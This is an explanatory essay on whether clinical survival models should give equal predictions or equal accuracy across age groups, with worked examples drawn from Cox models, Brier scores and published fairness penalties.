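# Equal predictions or equal accuracy across age groups as the fairness target for clinical survival models

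## How survival prediction works and what a fairness measure can compare

Clinical survival models predict how long a patient has until some event, most often death. Health services use these predictions to decide who gets scarce care first. For example, *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which helps doctors choose whom to refer early to a kidney specialist. A bad prediction can delay a patient's care, so researchers have proposed fairness measures, numbers that compare a model's output or its errors across groups of patients. They disagree about what to compare when the groups differ in age. One family of measures, which Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) brought to survival models in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, requires similar predictions for each group, such as patients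 below and above 65. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that this often makes no sense in healthcare because age is such a strong predictor, and they prefer a model that is similarly accurate for each group. A third view puts more weight on whether the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes within each group, and on what clinicians then do with them.

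### Survival times and the models that predict them

Survival analysis has dealt with age from the beginning. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the field to the life tables of the seventeenth century. John Graunt's, published in 1662, looked at the chance of survival for different age groups, and Edmond Halley used another in 1693 to price annuities.

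The quantity to predict is the survival time T, measured from an agreed starting point, such as diagnosis or hospital admission, to an event such as death. For many patients T is unknown because the study ends or they move away before the event is recorded. Their observations are called censored. A censored observation still gives a lower bound on T, because the patient was alive at the last contact. Leaving these observations out would bias the data by removing the patients who outlived the study. Most methods assume that, among patients with the same characteristics, the time of censoring is unrelated to the time of death. This assumption fails if, for example, the frailest patients miss appointments because they are too ill to travel.

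The six patients below are invented. The last two columns hold the output of an equally invented model.

| Patient | Age | Years observed | Status at that time | Risk score exp(f(x)) | Predicted 5-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 2 | died | 5 | 0.33 |
| B | 59 | 3 | censored | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 70 | 4 | died | 2 | 0.64 |
| D | 61 | 6 | died | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| E | 52 | 7 | died | 0.5 | 0.89 |
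| F | 67 | 9 | censored | 3 | 0.51 |

A survival model usually predicts a curve for each patient, the survival function S(t|x) = P(T > t | X = x), which is the probability that a patient with characteristics x is still alive after time t. The curve starts at 1 and falls, and the patient's median survival is the time at which it crosses one half.

Many models calculate the survival curve from the hazard, h(t|x), which is the rate of death at time t among patients who have lived that long. The two are related by h(t|x) = −d/dt log S(t|x), or equivalently S(t|x) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u|x) du). If the hazard stays at 0.05 a year for life, survival is exp(−0.05t), an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years.

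The most widely used survival model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, splits the hazard into two factors:

h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(f(x))

Here h0(t) is a baseline hazard that all patients share, and f(x) is a single number computed from the patient's characteristics. In Cox's version f(x) is a weighted sum of those characteristics, and in newer versions a neural network computes it. Either way, the patient's hazard is the baseline hazard multiplied by the same factor, exp(f(x)), at every moment, so the patient's survival curve is the baseline survival curve raised to that power. The table uses a baseline 5-year survival of 0.80, so Patient C, with exp(f(x)) = 2, has a predicted 5-year survival of 0.80² = 0.64.

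The model therefore produces both an ordering of patients by risk and a set of probabilities, and a fairness measure could use either. The probabilities can change while the ordering stays the same. For example, doubling every risk score in the table would preserve the ordering but lower patient C's predicted survival from 0.64 to 0.41.

### Scoring a prediction

The concordance index measures how well the model orders patients by risk. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the model gives the higher risk score to the patient who has the event first. A pair is comparable if the data show which patient that was. Patients B and C are not comparable because B left the study at three years and C died at four, so it is unknown whether B died before C. The table contains 11 comparable pairs, and the model orders 8 of them correctly, so the index is 8/11 = 0.73. Perfect ordering would score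 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

All three mistakes involve patient F, a 67-year-old with a high risk score who was still alive after nine years. Sorting the pairs by age group shows more:

- When both patients are above 65, the model orders 2 of 3 pairs correctly.
- When both are below 65, it gets the only comparable pair right.
- When an older patient died before a younger one, it is right in 5 of 5 pairs.
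- When the younger patient died first, it is right in 0 of 2.

The first two figures are within-group concordance and the other two are cross-group concordance. Wang and colleagues prove that the overall index is an average of all such figures, weighted by each one's share of the comparable pairs. If one group tends to die much earlier, there are few pairs in which the member of the other group dies first, so a model can order all of those pairs wrongly and still have a respectable overall index. Concordance imparity, a fairness measure by Zhang and Weiss, is the largest difference between groups in the share of pairs ordered correctly.

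The Brier score measures the error in predicted probabilities. At a chosen time, it is the mean squared difference between each patient's predicted probability of surviving that long and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is alive and 0 if the patient has died. At five years, patient C, who has died and had a predicted survival probability of 0.64, adds 0.64² = 0.41. Patient F, who is alive and had a prediction of 0.51, adds 0.49² = 0.24. The mean over the five patients whose status at five years is known is 0.17. Lower scores are better, and predicting 0.5 for every patient would give a score of 0.25.

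Patient B dropped out at three years, and the usual correction gives extra weight to the patients who stayed. Five patients were still under observation at year three and one of them left, so the chance of staying was 0.8, and each of the remaining four counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. The corrected score is again 0.17. In larger datasets the correction can change the score considerably, and its accuracy depends on how well dropout is estimated. Chen warns that when dropout depends on patients' characteristics, this form of the Brier score may no longer favour the true model. Age could easily be such a characteristic. Wang and colleagues estimate the dropout pattern separately in each group for their concordance figures.

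Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 200 patients a 30% risk of dying within five years and 60 of them die, the model is calibrated for those patients. If 90 die, the model greatly underestimated their risk. D-calibration applies the same idea to whole survival curves, using each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of death. If the curves are correct, a tenth of these values should fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1, and a chi-squared test checks whether they do. A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between patients. If it gives everyone the population's average survival curve, it is calibrated for the population as a whole but cannot rank any two people by risk.

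Chen cautions that many of these scores are improper, meaning that a wrong model can score better than the true survival distribution. The concordance index is improper for predicting death within a fixed period, such as ten years. Chen advises using several scores together. The caution applies to much of the fairness literature. A fairness measure that subtracts one group's score from another's has the same problem, since closing the gap might favor a worse model.

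In *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) tested whether gaps in these scores detect unfairness by introducing it deliberately. They took 29 published survival datasets, marked one group in each as disadvantaged, and damaged its data, either by shuffling the characteristics of a growing share of its members (from none up to 90%) or by removing more and more members. Then they fitted a model and computed the absolute difference between the two groups' scores. Under shuffling, the gap in the concordance index grew steadily, from about 0.02 to about 0.14 on the fitted line. Gaps in reweighted versions of the Brier score responded to both kinds of damage, as did gaps in a simple calibration check that compares predicted and actual numbers of deaths. D-calibration did not pass the test for either kind. The concordance result is a little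 less impressive than it looks, because shuffling a group's characteristics destroys the information a model needs for ranking, which is what concordance measures. The experiment shows that the gap responds to bad data, but not that every gap comes from bad data, which is the harder question with age groups.

### Three kinds of fairness measure

Chen sorts fairness measures for survival models into three kinds. The first requires similar predictions for similar patients, the second similar predictions across groups, and the third similar accuracy across groups.

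The requirement that similar patients get similar predictions is called individual fairness, and Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. In its standard form, the difference between two patients' predictions may not exceed a constant L times the distance between the patients: |m(x₁) − m(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂), where m is the model and d measures how unlike two patients are. If patients C and D are one unit apart and L is 0.05, their predicted survival probabilities of 0.64 and 0.72 violate the requirement, because they differ by 0.08 and the limit is 0.05.

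The result depends on how d measures the distance between two people, and no formula supplies that measure. Wang and colleagues give the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in most respects but may have a similar risk of stroke. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) extends the idea to time-to-event prediction and relaxes the rule about pairs. It compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, giving closer neighbours more weight. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a neighbour. If the definition is too narrow, some people have no neighbours and get a perfect fairness score by default, and if it is too broad, it includes people who are not really comparable.

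For age, the choice of d determines in advance whether predictions must be similar across ages. If age counts heavily in d, a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old are not similar, so individual fairness places no constraint on their predictions. If d leaves age out, two people with the same blood test results must receive nearly the same forecast, even if one is 50 and the other is 80. Individual fairness does not specify which version of d is right.

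Equal predictions, also known as demographic parity, compares only the groups' predicted risks or survival probabilities. In the table, the mean predicted 5-year survival is 0.80 for the three patients below 65 and 0.49 for the three above, a gap of 0.31. Calculating this gap doesn't require the patients' outcomes, so it can be done as soon as the model makes its predictions.

Measuring equal accuracy requires patients' outcomes. The experiment by Sonabend and colleagues follows the general method, which is to choose a score, compute it in each group and take the difference. In the table, leaving out the censored patient B, the 5-year Brier score is about 0.25 for patients above 65 and 0.05 for those below. The model therefore does worse for older patients by this score, though six patients are too few to prove anything. "Equal accuracy" becomes a definite requirement only once someone has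 chosen the score.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers on fairness in machine learning generally use a broader vocabulary, which developed around yes-or-no classification. The textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, covers the formal fairness criteria. Sonabend and colleagues write the main criteria in terms of a model's score R, a protected attribute S (here the age group) and the outcome Y, using ⊥ to mean "is statistically independent of".

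Equal predictions is also called independence, written R ⊥ S. It means that the risk score is unrelated to the group, so older and younger patients would receive the same distribution of scores.

Separation, R ⊥ S | Y, means that the score R is independent of the group S among people with the same outcome Y. Among patients who die within five years, the older and the younger would have the same distribution of risk scores, and the same would hold among those who survive. The groups' average scores may still differ, but only because the groups have different death rates.

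Sufficiency (Y ⊥ S | R) requires the outcome Y to be independent of the group S among people with the same score R. If a model assigns a 30% risk of death to some older and some younger patients, then under sufficiency the two groups die at the same rate. A model calibrated within each age group meets this requirement.

Equal accuracy does not correspond to any single one of these criteria. Wang and colleagues place concordance within and between groups under separation, because it starts from who died first and then compares the scores. The match is only approximate, since separation constrains the whole distribution of scores while equal concordance constrains one summary of it. Calibration compared across groups belongs with sufficiency. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so equal Brier scores are not equivalent to either criterion. Someone who calls for equal accuracy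 may therefore want something close to separation or something close to sufficiency, and a model generally cannot fully satisfy both criteria when groups die at different rates. All of these criteria concern groups, so they do not cover individual fairness.

### Two age groups with known survival

An artificial population with invented numbers makes the disagreements easier to follow. Half of its members are under 65 and half are over. Survival times follow an exponential distribution in both groups, with a mean of 20 years in the younger group and 5 years in the older.

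Suppose the hazard of death is constant at 0.05 a year for people below 65 and 0.20 a year for people above 65. This population fits the Cox model exactly, with exp(f(x)) equal to 1 for the younger group and 4 for the older. Five-year survival is exp(−5 × 0.05) = 0.779 in the younger group and exp(−5 × 0.20) = 0.368 in the older. With 1,000 people in each group, about 221 of the younger and 632 of the older die within five years. If we pick one person at random from each group, the older one dies first with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8.

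The ideal model for this population uses the true survival curve of each age group. Nothing else distinguishes people within a group, so the model predicts a 5-year survival of 0.779 for everyone below 65 and 0.368 for everyone above. In real populations, hazards rise with age, and a group "above 65" includes people of 66 and people of 95. But the simplification is very useful because the ideal model has no missing data, no badly fitted curve and no prejudice in its records. If a fairness measure finds a gap between the two groups, it can only come from the difference in how long they live.

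## The case for equal predictions across groups

Nobody knows the true survival curves of a real population. A health service has only its records, which past discrimination may have shaped. Supporters of equal predictions start from this problem, and the first to raise it for survival models were considering a particular waiting list.

### A waiting list in Maryland

Medicaid is the public programme that pays for healthcare for Americans with low incomes. Most states run programmes within it called waivers, because the state asks the federal government to waive some of the usual rules. Many waivers pay for care at home so that older and disabled people can stay out of nursing homes. Places are scarce, and the next one traditionally goes to whoever has waited longest, even if someone further down the list needs it more urgently.

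On October 1, 2019, the Maryland Department of Health began ordering its list of applicants by need, using a model that predicts how long each applicant has until admission to a nursing home. This is survival analysis with admission, rather than death, as the event. Keya and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, developed their fairness measures for such lists. They argue that unfair treatment by age, race or sex affects people's lives and therefore their data, so a model that doesn't correct for it will make discriminatory decisions. They want the risk scores that order the list to be independent of an applicant's age, sex and race.

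### When the recorded outcomes are suspect

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 300 people who will need a nursing home within two years. In the first group, all 300 get a bed. The second group lives where beds are scarce, so only 150 are admitted and the other 150 manage badly at home. A model fitted to the admission records will predict a risk of 30% for the first group and 15% for the second.

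This model will pass every check against the records. It is calibrated in both groups and may rank people equally well in both. Yet it places the second group lower on the list, although their need is the same, and people who went without a bed in the past now go without home care too. Comparing the predictions alone reveals the gap of 15 percentage points.

In a similar case from practice, a model used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need and underestimated the needs of Black patients (Obermeyer and colleagues, cited in *Competing Risks*, 2025). Costs understate need when a group gets less care for the same illness, and a model can predict costs very accurately without correcting this.

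Of the three standard fairness criteria compared in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), only the equal-predictions criterion does not use the true outcome. Errors in the recorded outcomes therefore affect the other two criteria and any measure of accuracy. The measures by Keya and colleagues use no outcomes, which Hu and Chen consider a major limitation, but this is the measures' main advantage if one distrusts the recorded outcomes.

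A second argument is that equal predictions give groups equal access to care when a risk score decides who gets it. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, each will get its proportional share of the places, however many there are. In *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, Do, Chang and colleagues (2023) mention organ transplants, specialist referrals and intensive care as rationed services for which models rank patients.

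The biased-data argument works in the example because the two groups have equal needs. If their true risks were 30% and 20%, equal predictions would replace one error with another. Someone who asks for equal predictions must therefore believe that the true risks are close, or have a reason to disregard the difference. The law sometimes disregards such a difference, for example when it requires pension schemes to assume equal life expectancies for men and women. Hu and Chen object that for age the true risks are usually far apart.

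Admission to a nursing home depends on decisions by families, doctors and institutions, so the record can easily understate need. Deaths are much harder to misrecord, but a supporter of equal predictions can reply that an accurate record of deaths may still reflect an injustice. If hospitals treated older patients less intensively than younger ones who would benefit no more, the older patients would die sooner than they had to, and the model would learn to predict shorter survival for them.

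This reply is reasonable, but it covers only part of the gap between two groups. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) proposes a causal model that divides such a gap into the direct effect of a protected attribute on survival, the effect through things the attribute influences, and differences in background factors correlated with it. Equal predictions remove all three, whether or not anyone would call them unjust.

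### The measures and the penalty

Keya and colleagues translate the requirement into a number that a computer can minimise. Their group measure leaves out the Cox model's baseline hazard, averages the risk scores exp(f(x)) within each group, and takes the largest deviation of a group's average from the average of the whole population:

F_g = max over groups a of | mean risk score in a − mean risk score overall |

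Of the six invented patients in the previous section, the three over 65 have risk scores of 5, 2 and 3, with a mean of 3.33. The three under 65 have a mean of 1, and the overall mean is 2.17. Each group's mean differs from the overall mean by 1.17, so the group measure is 1.17. It would be zero if both age groups had the same mean.

Their intersectional measure compares subgroups that combine several attributes, such as women above 65 or men below it. People at such intersections may suffer harms that a comparison of women with men, or of old with young, would average away. The measure takes the largest difference in the logarithm of the mean risk score between any two subgroups:

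F_ε = max over subgroups s, s′ of | log(mean risk score in s) − log(mean risk score in s′) |

F_ε is a difference of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of a ratio. If we treat the two age groups in the table as the subgroups, F_ε is log(3.33/1) = 1.20, meaning one group's average hazard is 3.33 times the other's. A limit on the ratio between subgroups also guarantees the same limit for the broader groups they make up.

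The usual way to fit a Cox model is to look at each death in turn and ask how likely the model was to pick out that person among everyone still under observation. When patient A dies after two years, all six patients are under observation and their risk scores add up to 13, so the model gives A a probability of 5/13, or 0.38. Training looks for the weights β that make these probabilities as high as possible overall, which is the same as minimising a loss −L(β), where

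L(β) = Σ over deaths i of [ βᵀxᵢ − log Σ over people j still at risk of exp(βᵀxⱼ) ]

Keya and colleagues add the fairness measure to this loss and minimise −L(β) + λF(β), where F is either F_g or F_ε. The number λ sets the penalty for unfairness. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary Cox model, and as λ grows, the groups' average risk scores move closer together. L still depends on the recorded outcomes, so the fitted model is a compromise between fitting the records and achieving parity. Keeping L makes sense only if the records have some value.

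λ has no correct value, so Keya and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the fairest predictions on a separate part of the data, provided that the concordance index fell by no more than 5%. They say that fairness in healthcare involves many stakeholders and that no single solution can settle it, and they offer their measures as options.

### Predicting death in the light chain study

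Data from Medicaid waiting lists are not public, so Keya and colleagues tested the method on substitute datasets. The most relevant one here, FLC, comes from a study of free light chains, which are antibody fragments that circulate in the blood. Higher levels are associated with higher death rates. The dataset covers 7,874 residents of Olmsted County aged 50 or over, about 28% of whom died during the study. The model used six characteristics, including age, sex and serum creatinine, and the group penalty compared people aged 65 or under with people over 65.

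A year later, Keya, Islam and colleagues extended the experiment to deep Cox models, in which a neural network computes the risk score (*Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Survival Models*). The table gives results for people who were not in the training data.

| Model | Concordance index | Brier score | Group measure F_g | Intersectional measure F_ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox, no penalty | 0.803 | 0.224 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
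| Linear Cox, group penalty | 0.777 | 0.195 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Linear Cox, intersectional penalty | 0.789 | 0.198 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Deep Cox, no penalty | 0.810 | 0.225 | 0.026 | 2.53 |
| Deep Cox, group penalty | 0.807 | 0.738 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Deep Cox, intersectional penalty | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the linear model, the group penalty reduced the group measure from 3.00 to 0.29. The size of the change is clearer from the intersectional measure. The highest average hazard among the subgroups was 17 times the lowest before the penalty and about twice the lowest after it. Ranking worsened modestly, with the concordance index falling from 0.803 to 0.777.

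The group penalty improved the Brier score on the test data from 0.224 to 0.195, which is surprising because pulling a model away from its best fit should make its probabilities worse. Keya and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting, saying that the ordinary model had learned accidental features of its training data and the penalty limited this. The ordinary model did score better on the training data, at 0.130 against 0.161 with the penalty. The penalty reduced the difference between training and test scores from 0.095 to 0.034.

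Those figures fit the explanation, but others do not. The ordinary model had very few weights and was fitted on about 5,000 people, so it had little room to overfit. It also ranked people slightly better on the test data than on the training data (0.803 against 0.794), whereas an overfitted model should rank them worse on the test data.

The improvement seems to be real. Hu and Chen reran the linear model on FLC ten times with the same penalty and the same age groups, and the Brier score, averaged over time, improved from 0.174 to 0.149. But a penalty for individual fairness, which uses no information about groups, lowered it to 0.141. This suggests that the benefit came from pulling everyone's predictions closer together, and that parity between age groups contributed little. An ordinary penalty on large weights might have worked just as well.

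The linear results were similar on SUPPORT, a dataset of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients, again split at age 65. The group penalty lowered the group measure from 0.28 to 0.06. The concordance index fell from 0.738 to 0.708, but the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.231.

With the deep model, however, the group penalty barely changed the ranking on FLC but raised the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.738. That is far worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% prediction, so the probabilities were useless, and they were just as bad on the training data. Hu and Chen found a smaller average rise, from 0.177 to 0.419, with very large differences between runs. The penalty would hardly affect a waiting list that uses only the order of the scores, but a patient told the predicted probability would be badly misled.

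The group measure, F_g, is also a poor guide to how similar the predictions are. Before any penalty, the deep model already scored 0.026 on it, far below the linear model's 3.00, although its highest subgroup had more than 12 times the average hazard of its lowest. F_g can mislead in this way because it omits the baseline hazard. Halving every risk score and doubling the baseline hazard changes no survival curve, but it halves F_g. A neural network can rescale all its scores like this without changing the Cox loss, which depends only on the ratios between them. F_ε is itself a ratio, so the rescaling does not affect it. With the intersectional penalty, the deep model's F_ε fell from 2.53 to 0.75 while its F_g rose from 0.026 to 0.25.

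### Equal predicted survival times

Do and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses by defining fairness as parity in the predicted survival time itself. The average predicted survival curve must be the same in every group at every time, Ŝ(t | group a) = Ŝ(t | group b).

Requiring equal average survival curves is much stronger than requiring equal average hazards. Suppose that everyone in one group has a risk score of 2.5, while half of an equally large second group score 1 and the other half score 4. Both groups average 2.5, so F_g is zero. But with a baseline hazard of 0.05 a year, average 5-year survival is 0.535 in the first group and 0.573 in the second. If there is room for a quarter of the people on the list, every place goes to the second group. In a Cox model, equal average survival curves rule out such differences in the spread of scores, because two different mixtures of hazards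 cannot produce the same average curve at all times. In more flexible models, the average curves can be equal even when individual predictions are spread differently.

To measure how far a model is from parity, Do and colleagues use mutual information, which is the amount one can learn about a person's group from their predicted survival time:

I(A, T) = average of log [ p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding group a and time t together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if group and time were unrelated. The result is zero only if they are unrelated. In the artificial population of the previous section, where 5-year survival is 0.779 below 65 and 0.368 above, knowing whether a person is predicted to be alive at five years gives 0.13 bits of information about their age group, where a full bit would identify the group with certainty.

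For whole survival times there is usually no formula for this quantity, so Do and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate it. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of patients and draw a survival time for each one from the model's predicted curve.
2. Pair each time with the patient's true group, and make a second set of pairs by shuffling the groups at random.
3. Adjust the second network so that it gives high values to the true pairs and low values to the shuffled ones. The better it can separate them, the higher the estimated mutual information.
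4. Adjust the survival model so that it fits the observed outcomes but makes the true and shuffled pairs harder to tell apart.

A number γ has the same role as λ. The method works with any survival model whose likelihood is differentiable, and it accounts for the baseline hazard because it acts on survival times.

Besides citing biased outcomes, Do and colleagues argue that equal predictions are a means to equal accuracy. Ordinary training often leaves predictions dependent on the protected attribute, which may make the model perform worse for some groups. Their first example is a deep Cox model trained on the FLC data without sex as an input. Its average curve for men was close to the observed one, but it predicted too many deaths among women. If removing the dependence closes such gaps, someone who cares only about accuracy also has a reason to want equal predictions.

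They tested this on FLC and on the Framingham heart study, with sex as the protected attribute, and on SUPPORT, with four groups by race and ethnicity. In each dataset, they applied the method to a deep Cox model and to DNNSurv and DeepHit, two neural networks that don't assume proportional hazards. The table shows how much each quantity changed relative to the same model without the penalty. The calibration figures use the average difference between predicted and observed death rates.

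| Dataset | Model | Gap in predictions | Gap in Brier score | Gap in calibration error | Gap in within-group concordance | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC (sex) | Deep Cox | −70.8% | −29.5% | +22.7% | −18.4% | +29.2% |
| FLC (sex) | DNNSurv | −68.6% | −31.3% | −19.0% | +8.4% | +146.9% |
| FLC (sex) | DeepHit | −63.5% | −20.2% | +39.6% | +20.9% | +137.3% |
| Framingham (sex) | Deep Cox | −3.6% | −1.5% | +24.1% | −6.2% | −2.9% |
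| Framingham (sex) | DNNSurv | −8.7% | −24.7% | +25.0% | −37.0% | +19.0% |
| Framingham (sex) | DeepHit | −1.4% | −4.1% | +4.3% | +0.8% | +4.8% |
| SUPPORT (race) | Deep Cox | −22.8% | −2.2% | +5.4% | +1.2% | +1.4% |
| SUPPORT (race) | DNNSurv | −19.3% | −1.6% | +2.5% | −17.3% | +20.0% |
| SUPPORT (race) | DeepHit | −24.7% | −5.6% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +36.7% |

The Brier gap shrank in all nine cases, and the overall Brier score never worsened by more than 5.4%. This supports the argument, but less strongly than it seems to, because Do and colleagues chose γ by looking for the smallest Brier gap on a separate part of the data, which made that gap the most likely to shrink. The gap in calibration error widened in eight of the nine cases, and overall calibration also worsened in eight. The gap in within-group concordance widened in five. Do and colleagues write that their method reduced most of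 the disparities they measured, but the share is closer to half if the gap in predictions, which the penalty directly targets, is excluded.

The method helped most where the groups already had similar outcomes. In the FLC data, 27% of the women and 28% of the men died during follow-up. There the penalty moved both predicted curves closer to the observed ones, and the Brier gap fell by 20 to 31%. In Framingham, 24% of the women and 40% of the men died. With the deep Cox model, the penalty moved the predictions towards the middle of the two observed curves, and the Brier gap barely changed. As with the biased-data argument, parity improves accuracy when the groups' true outcomes are nearly equal, and it helps less the further apart they are.

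Do and colleagues also deliberately cut the follow-up of men in the FLC training data from 15 years to as little as 7, which left many more men censored than women. The Brier gap of the ordinary models grew, but the penalty still reduced it at every length of follow-up while the overall score stayed within the 5% margin. An experiment on Framingham gave similar results. This is good evidence that the method copes with a group whose outcomes are missing. The experiments do not test outcomes that are recorded but wrong, like the admissions in the nursing-home example.

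The same tests applied Keya and colleagues' group penalty to a deep Cox model. It worsened the overall Brier score by 14% on FLC, 37% on Framingham and 39% on SUPPORT, and Do and colleagues suspect that the missing baseline hazard is the cause. A penalty by Rahman and Purushotham, which compares survival probabilities instead of hazards, changed the overall score by no more than 1.5%. Equal predictions therefore need not make a model's probabilities much less accurate, at least for sex and race, but the effect depends heavily on which version of the measure is used.

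Do and colleagues never apply their method to age, which they use only as an ordinary input for predicting death. Their method assumes that true survival time is independent of the protected attribute, which is far less plausible for age than for sex or race. They acknowledge this assumption and suggest relaxing it in future work, because some diseases affect the sexes or races differently for genetic reasons.

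Equal predictions remain a live research target. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, measure the largest deviation of any group's average survival probability from the population's, and add it up over time. To reduce it they leave the original model alone and blend its predictions with those of a much simpler one:

S_combined(t|x) = α S_original(t|x) + (1 − α) S_simple(t|x)

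If the original model is the ideal one for the artificial population and the simple model predicts the average 5-year survival of 0.573 for everybody, an equal blend predicts 0.676 for the younger group and 0.470 for the older, which halves the gap. A hospital could blend a commercial model in this way without access to its inner workings. Zhao and Ng test the method on deaths among 481 heart attack patients, with a simple model that uses only the length of the hospital stay, and on employees leaving their jobs. Both tests use gender as the protected attribute, so the direct evidence on equal predictions by age still comes mainly from the penalty of Keya and colleagues. That penalty would move older applicants down a list that puts the highest risk first.

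## The case for equal accuracy when age predicts death

Critics of equal predictions have used age as their main example. Hu and Chen used it in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) to criticise the measures by Keya and colleagues, and repeated the objection in 2024. Chen states it most plainly, saying that if we split patients at 65, asking for similar predicted times until death in both groups "would not make sense", and that equal accuracy is "a better notion of fairness".

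### Two claims in one argument

The argument is only a few sentences long in all three texts. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The measure by Keya and colleagues compares predictions only. It ignores how long patients lived and whether they died.
2. Age strongly predicts death, so true survival differs between age groups.
3. A model that predicts survival correctly will therefore give the groups different predictions, and the measure will count this as unfair. To pass, a model must be wrong about at least one group.
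4. A model can be similarly accurate for two groups without predicting the same survival for both.
5. For age, similar accuracy is therefore the better requirement.

The argument combines two claims, that equal predictions are the wrong target for age and that equal accuracy is the right one. The first can be true even if the second is false. Someone could reject equal predictions and instead aim for calibration within each age group, or for the lowest possible error in each group even if the errors differ between groups.

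Hu and Chen mainly criticise the missing outcomes, but the difference in true survival matters more. If two groups live equally long, a measure that ignores outcomes will not penalise a correct model.

### What a shared prediction costs

In the artificial population, true 5-year survival is 0.779 below age 65 and 0.368 above it. The ideal model therefore fails the test of equal predictions, with a gap of 41 percentage points between the age groups. A model that predicts the population average of 0.573 for everyone passes with a gap of zero, although it uses no information about individual patients.

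The Brier score shows what this costs. If a group's true survival is p and the model predicts q for all its members, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance, and even the ideal model cannot avoid it. The second is the error added by a wrong prediction. The average of 0.573 is about 0.205 away from the true probability in both groups, so predicting it adds 0.205² = 0.042 to each group's score.

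| | Below 65 | Above 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths within five years, per 1,000 | 221 | 632 |
| Deaths implied by the shared prediction | 427 | 427 |
| Brier score of the ideal model | 0.172 | 0.233 |
| Brier score of the shared prediction | 0.214 | 0.275 |

A shared prediction of 0.573 gives the best average score because it lies halfway between the two true values. For older people, though, its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a prediction of 50% would get. It overstates younger people's risk and understates older people's by the same large amount. The gap between the groups' Brier scores also stays at 0.06, so equal predictions do not produce equal accuracy here.

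Real differences in survival between ages are just as large. In the National Center for Health Statistics' 2022 life table for the United States, a 50-year-old could expect to live about 31 more years, a 65-year-old about 19 and an 80-year-old about 9. A model that predicted 20 more years for both 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds would be wrong by about 11 years for each group.

Errors of this size would change medical decisions. Suppose an operation is unpleasant now and brings no benefit for ten years. In the artificial population, the chance of living that long is 61% for the younger group and 14% for the older, and a shared curve would predict 37% for everyone. Some younger patients would refuse an operation that would have helped them, while some older patients would have it and die before it helped them. The same errors would affect end-of-life care. Medicare, the American public insurance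 for older people, covers hospice care once doctors certify that a patient probably has six months or less to live. If a model overstated older patients' survival, doctors might raise hospice too late, and the patients would spend their last weeks on treatment they might have declined.

Equal predictions require only that the average prediction be the same in each age group. A model that meets this requirement could still rank people correctly within each group, but it could not get the overall level of risk right in both.

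### How large the cost is in real data

Equalizing average predictions adds error that grows with the square of the difference between groups, so it depends heavily on which groups we compare. *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2022) reports that, for an ordinary Cox model on the light chain data (FLC), the largest gap between a group's average predicted survival and the population's was 0.209 for age and 0.003 for gender. If the model's predictions are right on average, shifting the most distant age group's predictions to match the population average would add about 0.209² = 0.044 to that group's Brier score. The same change for gender would add about 0.00001, which is negligible.

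Age matters less among people who are already very ill. In SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, the largest deviation by age was only 0.041, and removing it would add less than 0.002. The negative claim is therefore strong for a general population of older adults but much weaker for a hospital ward where nearly everyone is in danger.

The parity penalty improved the Brier score on FLC, as the previous section described, which seems to contradict the calculation. Hu and Chen's 2022 results help to explain this. The penalised model was still far from parity, with the highest average hazard among the subgroups by age and gender six times the lowest. Its log partial likelihood, which measures how well the model's relative risks fit the order of deaths, worsened from −6.37 to −6.69. This score does not depend on the baseline hazard, so the drop suggests that the penalty damaged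 the relative risks even as the probabilities improved. The experiment does not show that full parity between age groups would leave accuracy intact.

Hu and Chen add that shrinking every f(x) in a Cox model can make the model look fairer without changing how it ranks patients. Halving f(x), for example, replaces each risk score with its square root. For the six invented patients, this cuts the group measure from 1.17 to 0.41, but their order on a waiting list stays the same.

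### Two replies

The previous section raised the possibility that older patients die sooner because they receive worse treatment. That would justify correcting part of the age gap in predictions. Equal predictions would be justified only if worse treatment explained nearly all of the difference between 31 remaining years of life and 9, which is not believable.

Another reply is that a score for ordering a waiting list does not have to be a forecast. A health service might decide that age should not affect priority and adjust the scores accordingly. This policy is coherent, and the negative claim does not refute it. But the adjusted score only sets priority. Doctors should not present it to patients as their chance of survival, because it would badly mislead them, as the artificial population shows.

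### What patients gain from similar accuracy

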